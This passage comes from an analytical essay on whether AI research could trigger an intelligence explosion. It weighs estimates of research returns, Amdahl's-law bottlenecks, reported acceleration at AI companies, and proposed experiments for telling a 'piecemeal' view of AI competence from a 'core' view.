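The model works equally well whether software efficiency comes from thousands of small improvements or a few big ones. It has a threshold at *r* = 1, but this threshold is a property of research as a whole and, like the coordination threshold for firms, doesn't require any system's skills to combine in a new way.

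### What researchers know about *r*

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

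These estimates are weak, as Ho and Whitfill emphasise. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, which leaves out help from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, a technique developed largely in computer vision. The model behind the estimates comes from the study of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and it might not apply when the number grows a thousandfold. With enough researchers, it would also predict endless progress in five minutes, because it has no limit on how much research can happen at once.

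They tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI since late 2022 as the example. Over that period, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency improved about threefold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the critical value.

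A bigger problem is that AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think. If software improves but a company gets no more chips, it will have more AI researchers sharing the same computers. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which computing supplies two-thirds of research effort and labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing. Extra labour then has only a third of its full effect. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

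Labour may also be a poorer substitute for computing than this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which a parameter, ρ, describes how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is negative, computing sets a ceiling on the pace of research, however many AI researchers there are. If labour and computing start with equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting pace. That is four times for a ρ of −0.5, about 30 times for −0.2 and about 1,000 times for −0.1. Epoch AI, which has made the argument from bottlenecks, knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. Even a ceiling of 30 times would allow a year of software progress at the starting pace every 12 days.

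Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might help them do it better.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates more directly how strong the loop is today. It measures capability with Epoch AI's index, which is built on the single-number formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues. For progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, but sustained acceleration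 requires a factor of about four. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong. The gain also seems to have been growing recently.

### The last few tasks

Research consists of many tasks, and AI won't take them all over at once. Suppose that a project has 100 equal tasks that each take a day, and that each must finish before the next can start. If AI does a fraction *f* of them instantly, the project takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days, so it runs

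1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. This is known as Amdahl's law. Gwern's argument about the time that human approval takes uses the same arithmetic. The last column of the table shows a more realistic case, in which AI does its tasks 20 times as fast as people do.

| Tasks that AI does | Speed if they take no time | Speed if AI is 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
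| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 |

Each additional skill therefore speeds up the project more than the one before. Automating the first ten tasks saves ten days and makes the project about 11% faster. Going from 80 automated tasks to 90 also saves ten days, but it doubles the project's speed. If developers taught an AI one task a week, the project would speed up gradually for most of two years and then dramatically in the last few weeks. The last task need not be deep or unusual. It makes so much difference only because the others are already automated, and another task would have had the same effect if it had come last.

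Companies are still near the top of this table. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the rest of the work took as long as before, research and development as a whole would be about 1.35 times as fast. Another 25 percentage points would bring it to about twice the original speed, and 25 more to a little over four times.

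The same formula explains why a large speedup in one step can do little for the whole process. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design, using the figures in the first row. If generating designs was a fifth of the work, an AI that does it 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has used similar reasoning about coding at Anthropic. If programmers spend half their time on other work that has to keep pace with the code, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code they produce.

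The work that AI takes over last may also be much harder to automate than the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats automating this work as a separate condition for an intelligence explosion. In its model, software progress must make AI research labour plentiful fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and must also shrink the set of human-only tasks fast enough. The slower process determines the outcome, so a billion AI programmers wouldn't cause an explosion if people still had to choose research directions.

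Some steps in AI development take time whether people or AI systems do them. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a new generation now takes a year and three months of that is training, automating everything else would make the cycle at most four times as fast. Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

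People can also respond to a speed-up by taking on bigger projects. A team that finishes its experiments in half the time might run twice as many and not publish any sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions this as the traditional counterpoint to Amdahl's law, known as Gustafson's law, but argues that the bottleneck remains because the truly new part of a task still needs human effort. That would limit the speed-up for as long as people are better than AI at handling what is new.

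### Adequate at everything, superhuman at most things

Weak links also affect how good an AI will be when it can first do a whole job. To replace a person completely, it has to be good enough at every skill the job needs. Its skills develop at different rates, so by the time the worst is adequate, many of the others should be far above human level. AI Impacts calls this argument "uneven skills". For instance, when self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may notice bicycles much better than people do. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly when the cars become common.

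The same could happen with general competence. Suppose an AI agent that can run a shop keeps records as well as a person and bargains a quarter as well, and both skills double every year. In two years it will bargain as well as a person and keep records four times as well. An owner who waited until then to replace a human manager would see the quality of the shop's records jump, even though both of the agent's skills had improved steadily.

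AI Impacts isn't convinced that this would produce a large discontinuity. If it did, the same should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, but such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare. People also don't usually have to replace a worker all at once. Drivers already let computers navigate for them, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation, and the shop owner could have bought record-keeping software two years earlier.

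That reply works only for skills that people can borrow separately. As AI Impacts concedes, a computer that thinks very quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver think faster. Speed may also be the most important case in AI research. An AI that runs experiments in minutes is little help while a person must spend a day interpreting each one. Once the AI can also interpret them, research can suddenly go much faster. The uneven-skills argument therefore seems weak for knowledge and accuracy, which people can usually borrow through tools, but fairly strong for speed.

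### Every copy learns at once

Piecemeal progress can be fast if many skills are learned in parallel and none has to be learned twice. Developers can give a new skill to every copy of an AI model at once, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars, whereas a person who masters a trade has to teach it to apprentices one at a time. If 100 teams each taught their agents one new skill a month and shared the results, every agent would gain 1,200 skills a year, compared with twelve for a person learning at the pace of one team.

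Copying AI systems also enlarges the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that when AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. A thousandfold increase in researchers won't speed up research in proportion, because the AI researchers might duplicate each other's work or run out of useful things to do in parallel.

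AI Impacts doubts that copying can cause a jump by itself. Nearly every product takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce, and any program is easy to copy. When a better audio player spreads to millions of computers, it usually replaces one that was slightly worse. Similarly, by the time an AI matches an expert researcher, companies will already be running huge numbers of copies of one that falls a little short. Copying would increase the effect of a jump that had some other cause, and even without a jump it would help skills accumulate quickly.

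Hanson, who did more than anyone to argue against foom, has still forecast very fast growth, and copying is central to his forecast. In a 2008 essay, *Economics of the Singularity*, he divided history into periods of steady growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 900 years when most people farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

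Hanson thought the most likely cause of the next speedup in economic growth was digital copies of human brains, because factories could then make new workers as quickly as they made computers. He expected much of the economy to grow together, with no project far ahead of the rest. The forecast is a bold extrapolation from two earlier speedups, and Hanson presents no evidence that the next one must be as large. But it shows that someone can think intelligence is a mass of small tools and still expect the economy to grow more in a year than it has in all of history.

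### Signs of a speed-up

Some evidence suggests that the feedback loop has begun to matter. In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

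METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of this acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Evidently, AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it.

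The estimate is uncertain enough that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Using Anthropic's version of the capability index, METR gets 1.9, but the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

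The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), thinks the acceleration has a more ordinary cause. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause was the introduction of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first part of this account, reporting a 90% acceleration across the industry in April 2024.

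If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up at Anthropic is weak evidence of feedback. It would instead show that one training method can double the rate of progress, which looks more like Hanson's rare large innovation than many small ones. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so both explanations may be partly right.

OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February, it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. With loss in natural logarithms, the probability the models typically gave to the correct next token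 used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

The change may partly reflect delayed progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When the company solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once. The two rates imply that loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after. Spread evenly over the whole period, the combined drop would be about 0.05 a year, only about twice the slow rate. So overdue progress could explain most of the apparent sevenfold acceleration, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it does.

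Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indices show no matching break in their trends. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss on a fixed text wouldn't show.

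In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By the formula for successive tasks, fully automating the other 12% would speed up the work by only about 14%. Yet The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI may have started to make a difference in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that was too small or too recent to show up in the company's index.

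Forecasters have been cautious about a much larger acceleration. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they estimated an 18% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, even assuming that AI systems came to outperform people on month-long research projects. One reason for caution is that finding out whether a new algorithm has improved a model can take a long time.

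### From faster research to a faster world

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that even very fast AI research might change the world slowly. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast AI affects the world will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

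The argument from weak links also applies to society. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, with four for design and six for clinical trials and approval. An AI that designed it instantly would make the process 1.67 times as fast. Further improvements in design would add nothing until somebody shortened the trials. But the formula also predicts that change will accelerate once people deal with the slow steps, so effects that are modest for a long time may not stay modest.

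The researcher Ege Erdil is sceptical of an intelligence explosion for related reasons, but still expects fast growth. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode listed by Metacast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found an intelligence explosion implausible and expected the most important developments to come after 2045, but thought the economy would eventually double every year or two. In a debate with other researchers in November 2026, published by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

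Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also predicts gradual change. It says AI will become about 95% reliable at many tasks it could do only 1% to 5% of the time, but won't transform any one field, so "software will still be software". Mathematics already looks like an exception. Gradual improvement across many tasks could still have large effects, because a job that needs ten skills becomes practical only when all ten are reliable.

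How much other fields benefit from faster AI research depends partly on how well AI skills transfer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. If skills transfer well, an AI that learns to do AI research should soon be useful in medicine and law. If they transfer poorly, AI companies could speed up their own research enormously while progress in each other field still depended on its own data, training and experiments. AI developers would have far more help with that work than they have today, but they couldn't finish a five-year clinical trial in a week.

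## Observations that would tell the two views apart

Progress made skill by skill can be fast and can include jumps, so neither speed nor a jump shows what competence consists of. Observations that are much more likely on one view than on the other would be better evidence.

### How much an observation counts

The strength of a piece of evidence is the probability of observing it if one view is right, divided by the probability of observing it if the other is right. Each new observation multiplies the odds of the first view against the second by this ratio.

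As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with even odds between the two views and gives smooth progress over the next few years a probability of 0.9 if competence is piecemeal and 0.6 if it has a core. Seeing smooth progress multiplies the odds for the piecemeal view by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises its probability from 50% to 60%. Suppose they then see skills that nobody trained improve together with the trained ones, which had a probability of 0.1 on the piecemeal view and 0.6 on the other. This divides the odds for the piecemeal view by 6, to 1.5/6, or one to four, which lowers its probability to 20%.

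If the untrained skills had lagged behind instead, that result would have had a probability of 0.9 under the piecemeal view and 0.4 under the other, and the odds would have moved towards the piecemeal view by a factor of 2.25.

A confound is another possible cause of the same result. It weakens the evidence by bringing the result's probabilities under the two views closer together. If the "untrained" skill was actually common in the training text, its rise might have a probability of 0.4 under the piecemeal view, and the result would favor the other view by a factor of 1.5 instead of 6.

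### Smooth trends and thresholds

Smooth progress is especially weak evidence against a threshold, because people who expect one also expect smooth progress until it arrives. Suppose they think it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years. They would then give five smooth years a 75% chance. The piecemeal view can give them at most 100%, so seeing five smooth years shifts the odds toward that view by a factor of at most 1.33. Ten smooth years shift the odds by a factor of at most 2. Treating each of those ten years as separate evidence with a factor of 1.5 would give a total of 58, which is far too high.

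If the threshold depends on a part that nobody has built, years of smooth progress without that part are even weaker evidence against a threshold. Trends can also break without warning. Anyone who, at the end of 2025, had extended the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss would have missed the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain examined, whatever caused it.

### Leaving a field out of training

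A developer could test the two views by giving two copies of a model the same later training, except that one copy practises no chemistry. Suppose the full training raises the chemistry score by 20 points. Someone with the piecemeal view would expect the copy that skipped chemistry to gain perhaps 3 points, while someone who expects a core might predict 15.

Chemistry could still get in through biology problems, so researchers would have to search the training data for it. They would also have to teach both copies how to present an answer.

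Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to this test. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI progress, and judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, which mostly cover maths and programming, reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work.

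WeirdML scores kept rising at their old rate, so the extra speed didn't spread even to another kind of programming. That favours the piecemeal view. The evidence is weak, though, because WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Epoch AI also proposed its explanation after seeing the result.

### Whether skills arrive together

A second test would record when AI reaches a fixed standard in each of many skills. Researchers might choose 60 skills and test the best AI system on them every month for five years. If AI reached all 60 standards in that period, at random times, there would be about an 18% chance that five or more dates fell in the same month, but less than one chance in 2,000 that eight or more did. People who expect an integration threshold should predict a cluster of about that larger size. On the piecemeal view, the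 dates should be more spread out.

Companies release only a few major models a year, so the dates when skills appear will inevitably bunch somewhat. Researchers should therefore look for one release that brings far more skills than the others. The dates could also bunch because the skills were about equally difficult or all depended on one ordinary ingredient, such as memory.

A new training method can also cause a cluster, which should then appear when a company adopts the method. If the cause is a threshold in general ability, different companies should see the cluster at about the same level of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison because, as nostalgebraist noted, OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o, the OpenAI model from just before the change, a capability score of 127.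 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 on Epoch AI's index in 2024, but Anthropic's pace didn't pick up for another year. If the index measures both companies' models equally well, this suggests that the cause was a method more than a threshold.

### Adding parts to an agent

A third test would add memory, planning and self-checking to an agent, alone and in every combination. This is a factorial experiment, and it would compare eight versions of the agent, including one with none of the three parts. Suppose the basic agent completes 20% of its jobs and each part alone adds 5 percentage points. If the gains simply add up, the agent with all three parts would complete 35%. If it completes 60%, it exceeds that sum by 25 points.

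A surplus on one kind of job would be weak evidence of a core, since some jobs need both memory and planning. People who expect a core should predict a surplus across many unrelated jobs. A surplus can also appear because gains that multiply were added instead. If each of three parts doubles the success rate, an agent that starts at 10% should reach 80% with all three, while adding the separate gains predicts only 40%. Gains on long jobs often multiply like this, so a convincing surplus would have to exceed both predictions.

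Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues ran a complete experiment of this kind with tools in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026). Their agent translated 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. The agent could be given error messages from Lean's compiler, a search tool for definitions, and drafts from a smaller model specialised in such translations. The table shows how many translations were correct.

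| Other tools | Without error messages | With error messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Drafts | 24.5% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33% | 62% |
| Drafts and search | 36% | 60.5% |

Used separately, the three tools added 4.75, 13.25 and 41.5 percentage points. If those gains added up, the agent would score 79.25% with all three. It scored 60.5%, slightly less than with error messages alone. Zhang and colleagues think search became mostly redundant because it and the compiler draw on the same library of mathematics.

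The version without tools also had only one attempt, unlike the others, so the sum may count the benefit of extra attempts three times. But that benefit can hardly be more than 4.75 points, the whole gain from adding drafts. Correcting for it would still give a prediction of about 70%.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a form of self-checking). On questions that required several facts, a small Llama model averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. On school maths, it got 43% right with tools, reasoning and reflection, but 24% with all five.

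Adding up the parts' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores on the factual questions. When Liu also allowed pairs of parts to affect each other, predictions for combinations left out of the calculation got worse. The sum works mainly because one part matters far more than the rest, so this is weaker evidence that competence is a simple sum than it seems. In Liu's full results, having tools accounts for about 86% of the variation by itself. The instructions for using tools also contained the command for submitting an answer, and agents without those instructions scored close to zero.

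One combination did have a surplus. In the first run, the agent scored 0.284 with tools alone. Adding reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212, so if the two effects simply added up, adding both would have lowered it to 0.145. The actual score was 0.271, which was still no better than with tools alone. On the maths test, the surplus almost disappeared.

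Liu's parts were only paragraphs of instructions. "Memory", for instance, was an instruction to keep track of the facts the model had found. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, scored about the same with one part as with five, perhaps because it already planned and checked its work without being told to. If so, adding or removing the planning instructions wouldn't measure how much planning contributes.

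Other experiments with memory have also been disappointing. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that a scratchpad for notes helped none of ten models on long tasks. Six did worse, although two of those lost only about 0.03 on a scale where the best models scored around 0.9. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how stored facts can conflict with a plan. Some agents had both facts about a database and a plan they had written after failing. The plan's first step was to list the tables, and the agents usually did so even though the facts made this unnecessary. With five attempts, agents with only the plan solved 58.8% of 51 questions and agents with both solved 52.9%, a difference of only three questions.

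Researchers often summarise such experiments with Shapley values, which average how much a part adds across all possible orders of adding the parts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used them to compare planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They assigned each of these four jobs to either a weak model or a stronger one, and tested all 16 combinations. Using a stronger model improves the abilities themselves, which Liu's instructions may not have done. Modules with high values predictably improved performance when combined. But Shapley values can hide the surplus that matters here. If two parts do nothing separately and add 40 points together, each gets a value of 20, the same as if each had added 20 points by itself.

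Confounds are common in this kind of work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) notes that planning may prevent the errors that checking would have caught. Checking would then look useless in an agent that plans well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a comparison can't isolate the effect of memory if the prompt, the tasks or the computing budget also changes.

Some studies compare how much whole models and the scaffolding around them affect performance. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the differences in coding agents' ability to the model, 14% to the scaffolding and 5% to the particular pairing. It includes only models and scaffolds that had been tried in at least two combinations. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model explained 2.7% of the variation in which tasks agents solved and the scaffolding 0.3%, while the task itself explained 32%. But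 *DeltaScience* (2026) found that changing the scaffolding around one model raised scores on scientific problems by 11 points, while switching between models raised them by only 5 or 6. The results depend on how much the models and scaffolds in each study differ. If the models are about equally good, the scaffolding will seem more important.

None of these experiments found a broad surplus. But people who expect a core never claimed that a scratchpad and some instructions would supply it, so they would probably have predicted much the same results. The experiments therefore barely change the odds between the two views.

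### One general model or many specialists

A fourth test would compare a general model with the best team of specialists that the same money could buy. Drexler's 2019 account implies that the specialists should do at least as well. Someone who expects a core should predict that the general model does better, especially at jobs that no specialist covers.

The comparison is confounded if each specialist has to learn the same basics. Suppose each side has $100 million for ten fields, and learning English costs $8 million. The general model learns English once and has $9.2 million left for each field. Ten separate specialists start with $10 million each and have only $2 million each left after learning English. The general model could win easily even without a core. A fairer test would start all the specialists from one small language model and count its cost once.

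The theorem experiment gives a partial result. The specialised translation model got only 10.8% of the theorems right by itself. Its drafts raised the agent's success rate by an average of 0.9 points, but lowered it by 2 points when the agent had error messages. In a trial on 12 of the problems, however, a different specialised system, Aristotle, translated 11 correctly and the general agent translated 8. Zhang and colleagues didn't equalise costs, and 12 problems are too few to decide much. The translation model's weak performance is also poor evidence about what the best specialised systems could do.

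### The causes of a large gain

The fifth test would check whether one change explains most of a large improvement. Researchers would undo the changes one at a time and in combination, much as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Those experiments did not test changes to training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public training text and published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the gain. Since a better collection of text comes from many decisions about what to gather and discard, this looks like good evidence for Hanson's view.

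It has two important limits. The period begins after the Transformer was introduced, so the results can't include the largest known innovation. The models were also small. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms bring larger gains at larger scales, so model design could account for more of the progress in today's leading models.

Which view reasoning models support depends on what counts as one cause. According to Lorica, OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a capability score of 149, up from 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can be counted as a single change that explains most of this very large improvement, or as thousands of small causes, one for each training environment. Companies also began to give models more computing power to think with at around the same time, as Epoch AI points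 out, so reinforcement learning may be getting credit for gains that came from the extra computing power.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours something close to a single explanation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that AI's many methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a huge amount of text. The o3 result is hard to explain on this account, because ability rose a great deal while prediction hardly improved. Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only brought out abilities that GPT-4o already had.

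Outsiders usually can't run this test on the most important gains. If OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining came from several overdue changes at once, as gw suggests, only OpenAI could undo them separately and measure the effect of each.

### Predictions made in advance

People on both sides have already made predictions that events could test.

| Who | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
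| Hanson, 2008 | Digital copies of brains will probably come before AI written by programmers | Looks wrong |
| Drexler, 2019 | Substantially distinct systems will do translation and theorem proving | Wrong |
| Christiano, 2021 | Slightly better coding assistants will greatly speed up programming well before AI is overwhelmingly powerful | Right |
| Yudkowsky, 2011 | The critical event will be a first working prototype on an ordinary processor | Broad competence arrived differently |
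| Byrnes, 2025 | Language models will remain research aids, like search engines | Looks wrong |
| Byrnes, 2025 | A new, brain-like approach will need at most about 30 person-years to go from impressive to superintelligent | Open |
| Soares | One AI will master several sciences without separate training for its most impressive feats | Open |

Most of the settled predictions were about the route to capable AI, such as Hanson's about brain copies and Yudkowsky's about the processor. Both could be wrong without settling whether minds are made of many tools, as Hanson thinks, or have a core, as Yudkowsky thinks. Christiano's success is stronger evidence, since Yudkowsky thought partial versions might achieve little. But it supports smooth progress, which is a different claim from the piecemeal view.

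A correct prediction doesn't favour either view if both sides would have made it. In an online discussion of Drexler's model, one participant expected general designs to replace specialised tricks quickly and attributed this expectation to Yudkowsky's view. Another made nearly the same prediction but attributed it mainly to Drexler's.

After AlphaGo Zero, one of Hanson's readers named two findings that would push them strongly towards Yudkowsky's view: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and much the same throughout, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. Neuroscientists have reached no such consensus. The second finding depends on whether people measure the complexity of only the short program that trains a language model or of the enormous finished model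 as well.

Lorica reports a newer forecast by Pachocki that AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, researchers could use the fifth test to find out whether one breakthrough produced most of the gain.

### How each view can avoid refutation

Someone who believes in a core can always say the threshold is still ahead. They can attribute an AI's broad success to shallow patterns and its odd failures to poor vision or narrow training. If they also think language models lack the core, as Byrnes does, hardly any result from these models can count against their view. Someone with the piecemeal view can call any general mechanism one more tool, any jump an ordinary outlier, and any transfer the result of shared elements.

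Any of these replies may be correct in a particular case, but a view that can accommodate every result gains little support from any of them. Suppose that transfer to an untrained field could fall into five ranges, from almost none to almost complete. A vague view gives each range a probability of 0.2, while a more definite view gives 0.6 to the lowest range and 0.1 to each of the others. If transfer is very low, the definite view gains support relative to the vague one by a factor of 3. Otherwise, it loses support by a factor of 2. The vague view's losses are limited, but it can gain by at most a factor of 2.

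Before a test, both sides would have to say what result would change their minds. Hanson would need to say how much of a system's performance could come from a single tool before he stopped seeing it as one tool among many. Byrnes would need to name something a language model could do, without brain-like additions, that would persuade him it had a core.
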